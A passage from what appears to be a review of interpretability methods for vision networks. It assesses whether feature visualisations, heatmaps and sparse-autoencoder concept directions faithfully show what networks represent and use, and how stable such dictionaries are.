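*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes a picture until each channel's activations in several layers have much the same distribution as they do for reference photographs, instead of maximising a unit's activation. A picture that repeats a pattern everywhere matches poorly because it has too many high activations. For units in intermediate layers, the method also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that a beak detector's picture need not contain the grass that often surrounds birds. It can visualise a CRAFT direction by starting the relevance calculation from the direction's weights.

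A ResNet50 correctly classified 99.90 per cent of VITAL's pictures of the network's classes, compared with 29.43 per cent of MACO's. MACO did far better in Fel and colleagues' tests, which used different networks and settings, so a single accuracy figure for MACO means little.

A comparison of activations is a less independent test of VITAL, which optimises something very similar and so should do well on it. For an intermediate unit, VITAL's reference images are the crops that activate the unit most, so if those crops are misleading, the picture can be too. In one study, 58 people rated how closely pictures of such units resembled strongly activating crops, and VITAL's pictures scored higher than MACO's. This shows that VITAL reproduces what is in the crops, but not that the crops show what drives the unit.

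### How much a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to help a viewer predict a unit's response. They treat the unit as a function f that maps an image to a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation shows the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses. The viewer must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

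The viewer can guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses without looking at the images, and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network.

The proof uses two units, each computing a simple function of a one-pixel image with brightness x between 0 and 1. Both units output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one.

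| Brightness | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Unit B reaches 1 by a brightness of 0.5 and then stays there. A visualisation that shows the black and white pixels as the extremes is correct for both units. But at a brightness of 0.5, A's response is 0 and B's is 1, so the viewer cannot tell from the visualisation whether a unit's response there will be nearer the minimum or the maximum. Any single prediction for that brightness is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

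Of the kinds of function in the analysis, only constant functions and straight lines in one variable allow exact prediction. A limit on a function's slope helps if it is tight enough. Geirhos and colleagues say the argument extends to panels of the 5 or 10 strongest photographs, since two functions can also share those.

This worst-case result shows that, for some unit consistent with the picture, the viewer will fail to predict the response to some image. People could still do well on most units and most photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units that are easy to predict, but they did find a hint that simpler units are easier. Among 84 InceptionV1 units, people tended to understand a unit better if the optimiser's first steps pointed in nearly the same direction (rank correlation −0.36 between the turning angle and people's scores). However,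 people's scores were unrelated to how far the whole path strayed from a straight line (0.02), so Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### From output units to concept directions

Neither the layer-by-layer comparison of activations nor the correlation with human scores involved a learned dictionary. The theorem still covers concept directions, because a readout or an SAE code is also a function computed by a neural network. Extending the comparison to dictionary features would mean repeating it with photographs that have a high code for the feature, in place of photographs of a class.

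There is some reason to expect a similar result. Before the final conversion to probabilities, an output unit computes a fixed weighted sum of the previous layer's channels, so apart from a constant it is a readout along a direction in that layer. Training with labels sets this direction, whereas an SAE or NMF finds its directions by reconstructing activations. Still, combining channels was not enough to make the network process the pictures like photographs. Experiments would have to show whether the result also holds for SAE directions, newer networks or MACO pictures.

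### Active patches and what causes their activation

In vision transformers, heatmaps can also mislead because the attention step in each block adds information from other patches to every patch's vector. If a patch of bare floor receives information mostly from a patch of spilled pills, its vector may represent pills, and a code for pills may then be active on the floor. The heatmap correctly shows where the code is active, but a crop of that patch shows only floor.

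*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) uses the term "effective receptive field" for the patches of the original image that drive an activation. The paper's method, CaFE, finds these patches in three steps.

1. Take the code's value at a patch where the direction is active, usually the most active one.
2. Pass this value backwards through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to how much they contributed.
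3. Map the shares that arrive at each patch of the original image.

In a simple sum, if one input adds 7 and another adds 3 to make a value of 10, their shares are 7 and 3. Attention is more complicated because its weights depend on the image. Han and colleagues therefore use AttnLRP, a set of rules that accounts for attention when dividing the value.

They applied CaFE to Matryoshka SAEs trained on each layer of a large CLIP transformer, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. One direction, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but its effective receptive field was on spilled pills. They report that the direction is active only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

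Another direction seems to represent a roaring face. According to Han and colleagues, it depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth, though its activation could suggest that it detects only the mouth. If they are right, covering the eyes should lower the code even with the mouth visible. Someone who had seen only crops of the mouth would predict no change, so those crops would fail the prediction test.

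#### Inserting patches into a blank image

Attribution scores are estimates calculated from the unaltered image, so Han and colleagues tested them with an intervention. They started from a blank image, inserted patches of the original with the highest attribution scores first, and measured how quickly the code recovered. They compared this with inserting the most active patches first. In this example with invented numbers, the image has four patches and the code on the full image is 10.

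| Patches inserted | Code, ordered by attribution | Code, ordered by activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

Both orders end at the full image, but the average recovery (the area under the curve) is 88 per cent for attribution and 50 per cent for activation. In the real test, attribution recovered the codes considerably better than activation did across the layers. AttnLRP did better than the three other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. It gave a modest improvement even for directions whose heatmaps already matched their meaning.

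This is good evidence that the most active patches are often not the ones that produce the activation. However, an image with most of its patches blank is unlike anything in the training data, so the patches that are enough to activate a code in such an image may not be what drives it in a full scene. The test also does not show which property of a patch matters. If inserting the pills restores the code, the direction could still be responding to their colour or to small scattered objects.

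Gu and colleagues ran a separate check of attribution in a transformer, without blank images. They estimated which patch directions contribute most to a class-token code, then changed those directions. The code moved by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 when they changed randomly chosen active directions. The changes to the top directions were also larger, but relative to the size of the change, the effect was still about ten times as great (1.94 against 0.20 per cent).

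#### How often heatmaps mislead

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 directions in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match their effective receptive field. Such directions were rare before layer 9, and all of those early ones were active only at the class token. They were most common at layer 22, at about 14 per cent, and many stood for abstract or composite ideas such as "knight in armour" or "three".

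By this count, the heatmap highlights roughly the right place for about six in seven directions, even in the worst layer. The figure is uncertain because the judgements are subjective and the first 100 directions may be unusual. The first codes of a Matryoshka SAE normally belong to its smallest group, which covers the broadest concepts, so the whole dictionary might contain a smaller share of mismatches.

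The count supports showing the most active patches for early layers, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does, but such patches need more caution in late layers. Likewise, success in the 2026 pointing task shows that people can predict where a direction is active, but in late layers its cause may be elsewhere.

The mismatch comes from attention, so switching from directions to channels would not remove it. Han and colleagues did not test channels, so their results cannot show whether heatmaps are more reliable for directions or for channels. Heatmaps for convolutional networks should be less affected, although in late layers each position can depend on a large region of the image.

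### Does a purer unit have a truer picture?

The case for picturing directions instead of channels often rests on an argument from purity, which has four premises.

1. A concept direction responds to one pattern, while a channel often responds to several.
2. The images that activate such a direction most strongly all show that pattern.
3. A viewer can separate the pattern from everything else in those images.
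4. The same pattern explains the direction's weaker responses and how its response changes when an image is edited.

If all four are true, someone who has seen the picture can make the right predictions, and the picture is faithful.

The evidence that directions respond to one pattern is strongest for the images that activate them most, which most of the human tests used. If a direction is pure only at the top of its range, like the parrot direction, a viewer cannot predict its weaker responses. Purity over the whole range would solve this problem, but a researcher has to establish it from images across that range because the picture does not show it. The same point follows from the theorem, since many functions are compatible with the picture of the maximum, and purity depends on which one the network computes.

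Purity helps most with the second premise. If a unit responds only to dogs, an optimiser cannot blend a dog with a bathtub, and there is no second pattern for a set of nine photographs to miss. But one pattern can have several appearances. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit for grocery stores, which must respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront. "Grocery store" predicts its responses well, but a single optimised image may mix the two views into something that resembles neither, so the unit needs several pictures. Purity also doesn't ensure that the network processes a synthetic picture as it would a photograph. InceptionV1's output units were each trained to detect a single class, yet the network processed their synthetic pictures differently from photographs for most of its depth.

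The third premise does not follow from purity. The stripe direction in the first section was perfectly pure, yet a viewer could have labelled it "lorry" from its panel. In a transformer, the viewer may also be looking at the wrong patch, as with "Despair". Testing the direction on photographs that lack one of the candidate properties, or that have been edited to remove it, addresses this problem directly. These tests would be just as useful for a channel.

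Even a correct label for a direction does not specify how strongly the direction responds to different images that fit the label. A direction for birds might respond equally to all birds, or ten times as strongly to those that fill the frame. A viewer who has seen only the photographs with the strongest responses cannot tell which is true, but a panel of photographs from the whole range of responses would help.

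A picture can be faithful even when the channel is polysemantic, since a panel with enough images can include both the cat faces and the car fronts that activate it.

The best direct evidence for the conclusion is Colin and colleagues' experiment with matched image categories, in which people made better predictions about new photographs for directions than for channels. But they were choosing between unedited photographs from the two ends of a unit's ranking. A much fuller test would run Gu and colleagues' matched pairs on channels and directions from the same layer, and include edited copies and photographs from the middle of the range.

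## Whether the network uses the direction

A picture can accurately show what a direction represents even if the direction has no effect on the network's output. The direction for printed dates in the first section had no effect because the next layer's weights mapped it to zero. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, or estimate the effect of such a change.

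### Reconstruction, replacement and removal

Papers on dictionaries report three kinds of result that can each sound like evidence of use:

- reconstruction, or how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals
- replacement, or how accurate the network remains when it continues from the rebuilt activations
- removal, or how the output changes when researchers remove or strengthen one direction.

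Reconstruction and replacement test a whole dictionary, while removal tests a single direction. Their results can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a layer with two channels, channel 1 is 20 for a bird on grass and 0 for a bird in the sky, and channel 2 is 2 for species A and 0 for species B. The classifier computes a₂ − 1, where a₂ is the value of channel 2, and predicts species A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. A dictionary with a single direction, for grass, reconstructs channel 1 exactly but always sets channel 2 to its average, 1.

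| Photograph | Activations | Rebuilt activations | Original score | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A on grass | (20, 2) | (20, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Species A in the sky | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Species B on grass | (20, 0) | (20, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Species B in the sky | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

Channel 1 has a variance of 100 and channel 2 a variance of 1, so the dictionary captures about 99 per cent of the variance. But the classifier can only guess, and removing the grass direction doesn't change its score. A dictionary that kept channel 2 and averaged channel 1 would capture about 1 per cent of the variance and preserve every classification. The drop in accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues found for the class "Train" is a real example of the same problem.

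Good accuracy after replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions is better evidence than a small reconstruction error, because it shows that the dictionary as a whole preserves the information needed for classification. It does not show which directions carry that information, and many may be irrelevant to the output.

### Replacing the MLP blocks of a transformer

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement tests on CLIP. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The MLP is the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. A cross-layer transcoder predicts each MLP's output by summing contributions from the sparse codes of that layer and all earlier layers.

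The researchers replaced the outputs of CLIP's MLPs with these predictions and measured zero-shot accuracy, where CLIP picks the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The table shows the accuracy percentages for ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with twelve layers, and transcoders with at most 128 active codes per token in each layer.

| Dataset | Original | Class token only, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
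|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

The transcoders captured about 90 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs on all three datasets, but accuracy ranged from unchanged to more than 11 points lower. Replacing the MLP outputs for the class token alone did not lower accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that this is because the token's reconstruction draws on many layers, so an error in one matters less. Replacing only the class token's outputs is also an easier test, because attention still supplies the token with information from patches whose MLP outputs were not replaced.

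Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to accuracy. For a CLIP model with smaller patches, two types of transcoder each captured 93.7 per cent of the variance on CIFAR-100, but after full replacement one gave an accuracy of 62.5 per cent and the other 58.8 per cent. The original network's accuracy was 66.0 per cent.

Part of the loss may come from unfamiliar inputs. The transcoders were trained on CLIP's original activations, but during full replacement each one receives activations altered by earlier replacements, so errors build up from layer to layer. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both information that the codes fail to capture and errors the transcoders make on activations unlike CLIP's own.

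The comparison was with ordinary transcoders, which use only their own layer's codes and gave similar results (70.10 per cent on ImageNet-100 after full replacement). It did not include channels. A comparable test for channels would keep each MLP's 128 most active hidden channels and set the rest to zero.

In a further experiment, the researchers ranked the twelve layers for each image by how much each contributed to the predicted output of the last MLP, then removed some of those contributions. Removing the top layer's contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent, and keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.56. On COCO, removing the top layer lowered the score by only 0.28 points. The experiment identifies influential layers, but each layer's contribution combines many codes, so the result does not show whether CLIP uses any particular direction.

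### Suppressing a direction in CLIP and DINOv2

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) remove single directions and use exemplar images to predict the effect. A user selects part of a photograph, such as a bird's wing, and sees exemplar images for the SAE codes most active there. If the images for one code suggest "blue feathers", the user can suppress that code and check whether the network's output changes as expected.

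Like Gu and colleagues' edits, this edit adds only the difference to the original activations, so the SAE's reconstruction error cannot cause a change in the output.

For classification, the researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 codes on patches from layer 11 of CLIP. They also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's class token, and it recognised 200 bird species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. They illustrate four edits.

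| Photograph | Direction suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed feature. This is more convincing than a change of prediction alone, because an edit that only damaged the activations could have led to any of the other 199 species. But each example is a single photograph, and Stevens and colleagues do not report how often such edits succeed. The results also concern a classifier they added to CLIP, and that classifier may rely on different directions from those CLIP uses to match photographs with captions.

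For segmentation, they trained a classifier on DINOv2's patch representations to assign each image patch to a category such as "sand" or "water". When they suppressed a direction for sand at every patch of a beach photograph, the classifier relabelled the sand as ground and water, and the labels of the other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a direction for cars also removed a van from the segmentation, which suggests that the direction covers more than cars. Suppressing a direction for beds left the pillows labelled "pillow" but changed the bedspread's label to "table".

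The researchers take the unchanged patches as evidence that the directions are nearly independent. How convincing this is depends on the strength of the edit. Setting a code to zero has no direct effect on patches where it was already zero, so those patches should keep their labels. Pushing the code below zero would be a harder test because it would alter every patch, but a ReLU code is never negative for a real photograph.

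Even setting a code to zero can produce an unnatural combination. The blue-feather code is zero in most patches, but a patch with every other property of a blue jay's wing and no blue may not occur in any photograph. Stevens and colleagues did not check how close the edited vectors were to real activations. They also didn't suppress channels in the same way, so the examples show that some SAE directions affect the output, but not that they do so more selectively than channels.

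### Editing the weights of a classifier

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) changes the network's weights instead of its activations. The main experiments use ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. An SAE learns directions from the 512 channels that feed the last layer, and for each class, Flovik finds the direction with the strongest average code.

Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from channel j to class i, and cⱼ the direction's component in channel j. To suppress the direction, the method replaces each weight with

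wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|),

where α sets the strength of the edit. To strengthen the direction, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Suppressing the "church" direction reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the church direction changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball", as did strengthening the golf-ball direction. The suppression results were similar for ten SAEs with different starting values and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the side effects were larger.

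But the edit does more than remove a direction. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α is 1.25. The edit then multiplies the weights from the three channels by 0.25, 0 and 1, so channel 2 no longer affects any class, even in photographs where the direction's code is zero. The formula also doesn't use the sign of cⱼ, so strengthening a direction amplifies channels that the direction would lower.

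The small side effects therefore show that the affected channels, as a group, matter mostly for one class. With 512 channels and ten classes, each class may have some channels that matter mostly for it, and switching off the few that contribute most to "church" might work just as well. Flovik's main comparisons are with ROME, a weight-editing method adapted from language models, and with adding an SAE direction to the activations. Both also reduced accuracy on the chosen class to nearly zero with few side effects, but neither comparison involves switching off individual channels.

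Changing the last layer's weights leaves the activations within their natural range. But multiplying a channel's weights by 0.25 gives the same output as multiplying its activation by 0.25, so the classifier effectively receives a combination of values that may not occur in photographs.

A picture of a direction is not enough to establish that the network uses it. In one experiment, the strongest images for a "tower" direction included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing the direction lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and hardly affected churches. Flovik attributes this to the network's ability to recognise churches by other features as well, such as stained glass.

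To measure how much a class relies on a direction, Flovik calculates the smallest α that reduces the class's score, without its constant term, to zero. If two channels contribute 2 and 1 to the score and the direction's components are 0.6 and 0.8, this threshold is 1/0.6, or 1.67. A high threshold may mean only that the direction involves many channels. A direction of length one spread evenly over four channels has components of 0.5, and one spread evenly over 100 has components of 0.1. If a class relied entirely on the channels in its direction, the threshold would be 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

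### Estimating importance from gradients

Removing every direction in turn takes many runs of the network, so researchers often estimate the effect from gradients. Gradient times input multiplies each code uᵢ by the slope of the class score Y with respect to that code:

Iᵢ = uᵢ · ∂Y/∂uᵢ.

This predicts how much the score would fall if the code went to zero, assuming that the slope stayed constant along the way.

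Fel and colleagues, who put K-means, PCA and NMF into a common formulation, compared ways of estimating a concept's importance in the same paper. Some concepts may help only with reconstruction. Their example is grass, which can be prominent in photographs of St Bernards but irrelevant to recognising the breed.

In the penultimate layer, the score is a weighted sum of the activations. If wᵢ is a concept direction, q the class's weights and b a constant, the score on the rebuilt activations is

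Y = b + u₁(w₁·q) + u₂(w₂·q) + …

The gradient for concept i is wᵢ·q, so gradient times input equals the exact change from removing the concept. The table compares gradient times input with two other measures for an invented photograph of a St Bernard. ACE and ICE use the gradient alone, and CRAFT uses the Sobol index.

| Concept | Code | Gradient | Gradient times code | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
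| Fur | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Collar | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Water | 6 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.26 |
| Grass | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient alone ranks the collar first, although the collar is hardly present. The Sobol index measures variation in either direction, so it ranks water second even though water lowers the score. Grass has the highest code but no effect.

To test importance estimates, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the most to the least important and recorded how quickly the class score fell. They also added concepts to an empty representation, and checked whether the estimates correlated with the effects of random removals. They proved that in the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible results on all these tests.

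The proof does not extend to earlier layers, where the score may level off. Suppose the score equals a concept's code up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger codes. At a code of 3 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the concept no importance, but removing the concept would lower the score by 1. In a ResNet50, the estimates became less accurate further from the output.

These tests also depend on artificial activations. Fel and colleagues measured how far complete reconstructions were from the nearest real activation vector. In EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, the distance was 1.76 for K-means, 1.98 for NMF and 2.44 for PCA. The methods differed much less in the other two networks. But these distances don't cover vectors with some concepts missing, which may be further from anything the network normally processes.

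A concept that the network relies on can also cause errors. In about 90 per cent of lemon photographs, the most important concept was the texture of the peel, and the same texture led the network to classify an orange as a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time.

### The matched comparison with channels

The human experiments with matched pairs also provide the most direct comparison of how important the channels and directions are. The result of this comparison changed between the two versions of the paper.

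The 2024 version, *Local vs distributed representations*, set each unit to zero on the 300 photographs that activated it most and measured the average drop in the class score. It concluded that ResNet50 relies significantly more on directions than on channels. This was true in all but one part of the network, and the difference grew with depth.

The 2026 version uses gradient times input to compare each direction with the channel it came from. For ResNet50, the difference is not significant (p = 0.36). For VGG16, which the earlier version did not include, directions have a slight advantage (p = 0.001). The paper describes directions as at least as relevant to decisions as channels, and does not address its earlier, stronger claim.

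At least two things changed for ResNet50. Gradient times input replaced actual removal, and the two methods can give different results in the earlier layers that supplied most of the units. The statistical test also changed, from one that compares directions and channels as separate groups to one that compares them in pairs. The papers do not show which change caused the different result.

The original test was biased towards directions. The researchers fitted only ten directions to each channel's photographs, so each direction accounts for about a tenth of the layer's activations on average, while a single channel in a layer of 2,000 accounts for about a two-thousandth. Setting a direction to zero is therefore usually a much larger edit than setting a channel to zero, and the gap widens with depth because ResNet50's later blocks have more channels. If the researchers also rebuilt the activations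 from the remaining directions, part of the drop may have come from reconstruction error, which zeroing a channel does not introduce.

This bias does not explain why the result changed, because gradient times input also adds up the effects of all the channels in a direction. But even the advantage in VGG16 could partly reflect the size of the units. Researchers could correct for this by scaling every edit so that it changes the activation vector by the same amount, and by including random directions as a baseline.

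Neither version reports whether the activations stay within their natural range. Zero is a common value for a ReLU channel, and removing an NMF direction from a reconstruction cannot produce negative activations, but the resulting combinations of values may still be unusual. Gradient times input avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the activations, but it describes the effect of a very small change, so the effect of removing the direction has to be extrapolated.

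The researchers considered choosing each channel's direction by importance but rejected this because they had not chosen the channels that way. In ResNet50, people understood the directions better than the channels, but the later analysis found no significant evidence that the network relies more on the directions.

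## Whether another dictionary would give other pictures

A channel is part of the trained network, so it stays the same whoever studies it, but concept directions also depend on the method used to find them, the size of the dictionary and the random numbers that set its starting values. If a second run finds different directions, the pictures of the same layer will also differ, and a researcher may draw different conclusions about what the layer has learned.

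### Matching two dictionaries

To compare two dictionaries of the same size, researchers pair each direction in one with a direction in the other, and choose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, use this average as a measure of stability. If every direction has length one, it is

S(D, D′) = max over pairings p of (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ·d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎,

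where n is the number of directions and p(i) is the partner of direction i. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The table gives the four similarities.

| | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |

Pairing the directions in the order listed gives an average of 0.3, and swapping the partners gives 0.9, so the stability is 0.9. The second run found one direction exactly and the other only roughly.

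Fel and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary four times, changing only the random seed. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the stability was 0.54. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the training data had a similar effect. As a first approximation, they take a value near 0.5 to mean that half of the directions reappear in the next run. But the average similarity would be the same if every direction reappeared about 57 degrees from its old position. All of the pictures might then change somewhat, whereas half would stay the same under the first reading. Their example is the second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run, which had no counterpart in another (the similarity was 0.58).

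The score compares decoder vectors, but the exemplar photographs depend on the encoder. Comparing the photographs that most strongly activate each code in a matched pair would test more directly whether the pictures change between dictionaries.

### Building directions from real activations

An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere in activation space. In Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one. From the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can build (0.3, 0.7) but not (1, −1). The dictionary is D = WC, where the rows of C are activation vectors and each row of W holds the weights for one direction.

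DINOv2 produces about 250 million patch vectors for ImageNet. That is too many to use as the rows of C, so Fel and colleagues summarise them with 32,000 K-means centres, which stay fixed during training. Because these centres miss some extreme activations, a relaxed version adds a small learned vector of limited length to each direction. The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 directions for DINOv2.

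| Method | Stability | Variance captured | Highest similarity between two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% | 0.84 |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% | 0.73 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% | 1.00 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% | 1.00 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% | 0.97 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is far more stable than TopK and captures only 0.2 percentage points less variance. The two versions of NMF are equally stable but reconstruct the activations much less accurately.

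Part of the gain in stability may come from the dictionary's starting directions. In the published code, each direction starts at one of the K-means centres, in a fixed order, so if the four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same directions. Starting ordinary TopK SAEs from those centres would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint itself.

The constrained directions are also more alike than TopK's. About 17 per cent of their total squared length lies along a single axis, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK, as calculated from the stable ranks Fel and colleagues report. Directions that share an axis are easier to match across runs, even if they represent different patterns. Scoring random averages of the centres would give a baseline for this effect.

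The constraint may also make it harder to isolate a pattern that never occurs alone. If stripes appear only on zebras and tigers, every weighted average of activations that includes stripes also includes some animal, and the relaxation allows only a small correction.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score 1 for stability. Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could recover known objects. They made collages of four objects each, trained SAEs with one code per type of object, and measured how accurately the best code for each object indicated whether it was present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent with TopK. The collages drew on 9 to 20 types of object, so if all types were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of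 the time. Compared with that baseline, TopK did poorly and the archetypal SAE's lead is substantial. But these SAEs had at most 20 codes, and the result may not carry over to dictionaries with thousands.

### What each design presupposes

Different kinds of SAE can produce different dictionaries, even if each kind is perfectly stable across training runs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and misses concepts arranged differently.

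Their argument starts from the region of activation space where a code is active, which for a ReLU code is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The code can therefore single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a network represents small, medium and large wheels with readouts of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU code can respond to small wheels alone or to large wheels alone, but a code that responds to medium wheels must also respond to small or large ones.

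A TopK SAE without biases can separate concepts by angle but not by magnitude. Doubling an activation vector doubles every readout and leaves their order unchanged, so the same codes stay active. TopK also gives every input the same number of active codes, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of ways.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on artificial data. In two dimensions, ReLU codes identified a cluster perfectly (F1 score of 1) when a flat boundary could separate it from the others, but scored at most about 0.5 when other clusters surrounded it. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK captured 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when the number of active codes exceeded the cluster's dimension.

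They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures how far an activation vector is from a set of learned landmarks. It turns the distances into non-negative codes that add up to one, and gives distant landmarks a code of zero. With landmarks at 1, 2 and 3 and a suitable scale, a medium wheel would activate only the second code, and a wheel halfway between small and medium would set the first and second codes to 0.5 each.

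On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best codes matched the classes more closely than the other SAEs' best codes did. This is limited evidence that SpaDE finds better concepts, because the test treats each class as a concept and SpaDE, which is based on distances, is well suited to finding clusters. Hindupur and colleagues also considered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a photograph usually contains several patterns at once. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data and do not claim that it is the best SAE. Their artificial tests show that two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations while isolating different concepts, so the lack of a picture for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks that concept.

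### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

Most of these designs assume that a concept is a single direction whose strength can vary. Some concepts may instead vary in several ways, or in a cycle, as the orientation of a curve does. Suppose a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ), so that all orientations form a circle. An SAE with the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point on the circle. It represents a curve at 45 degrees with codes of 0.71 on each of the first two directions. Its four pictures would show curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and none would show the 45-degree curve.

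A second SAE could learn the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees and do equally well. The stability score between the two would be only 0.71, and their pictures would show different orientations. Neither dictionary would be wrong, because they divide the same circle at different points. This could explain some of the disagreement between real SAEs, but the stability score alone is not enough to tell how much.

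*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for structure of this kind in DINOv2, using an archetypal SAE with 32,000 directions and eight active codes per token. Some directions came in opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts, which suggests two ends of one scale. The signed version of the stability score that *Archetypal SAE* uses would count such opposites as a perfect match. Three directions were active throughout the dataset and encoded a patch's position in the image. Many others formed clusters of similar directions, whereas the superposition hypothesis predicts directions nearly at right angles to each other.

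The clusters are weaker evidence than they appear, because archetypal SAEs produce more similar directions than ordinary SAEs do on the same network. A separate analysis avoids this problem by using the patch vectors themselves. Within one photograph, they formed a connected set with few dimensions and changed smoothly across objects, even after the researchers removed the components that encode position.

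To explain these findings, Fel and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of points from several bounded regions. The corners of each region are typical examples, which they call archetypes. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" in a region for animals, "brown" in a region for colours and "fluffy" in a region for textures. This is plausible because each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads.

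The researchers call their evidence preliminary. In one test, ten archetypes were enough to reconstruct the patches of an image as well as the SAE did, but each image had its own archetypes, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. In a second test, straight lines between two patch vectors quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. Such paths would stay close for almost any curved set, because they pass through real activations by construction.

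If the hypothesis is right, activations from one layer may not determine a unique set of regions. For example, adding three line segments of equal length, at 60 degrees to one another, produces a regular hexagon, but so does adding two triangles that point in opposite directions. No one can tell from the hexagon alone which shapes were added. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

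The hypothesis also implies that pushing an activation far enough along a direction would take it outside the region of real examples, so a synthetic image optimised for the largest readout might exaggerate the concept.

### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with small groups, called blocks. Their block-sparse featurizers resemble SAEs but choose which blocks are active instead of which individual codes. If block g has the codes z_g and the directions D_g, the reconstruction is

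x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G,

with all but a few blocks set to zero. In the simplest version, an encoder computes all the codes and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, where a block's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared codes. Codes inside an active block can be negative, so a block can reach every point in its plane or higher-dimensional space. A second version ties the encoder to the decoder and keeps the directions within each block at right angles. A third shrinks every block's norm by a set amount, so that weak blocks fall to zero.

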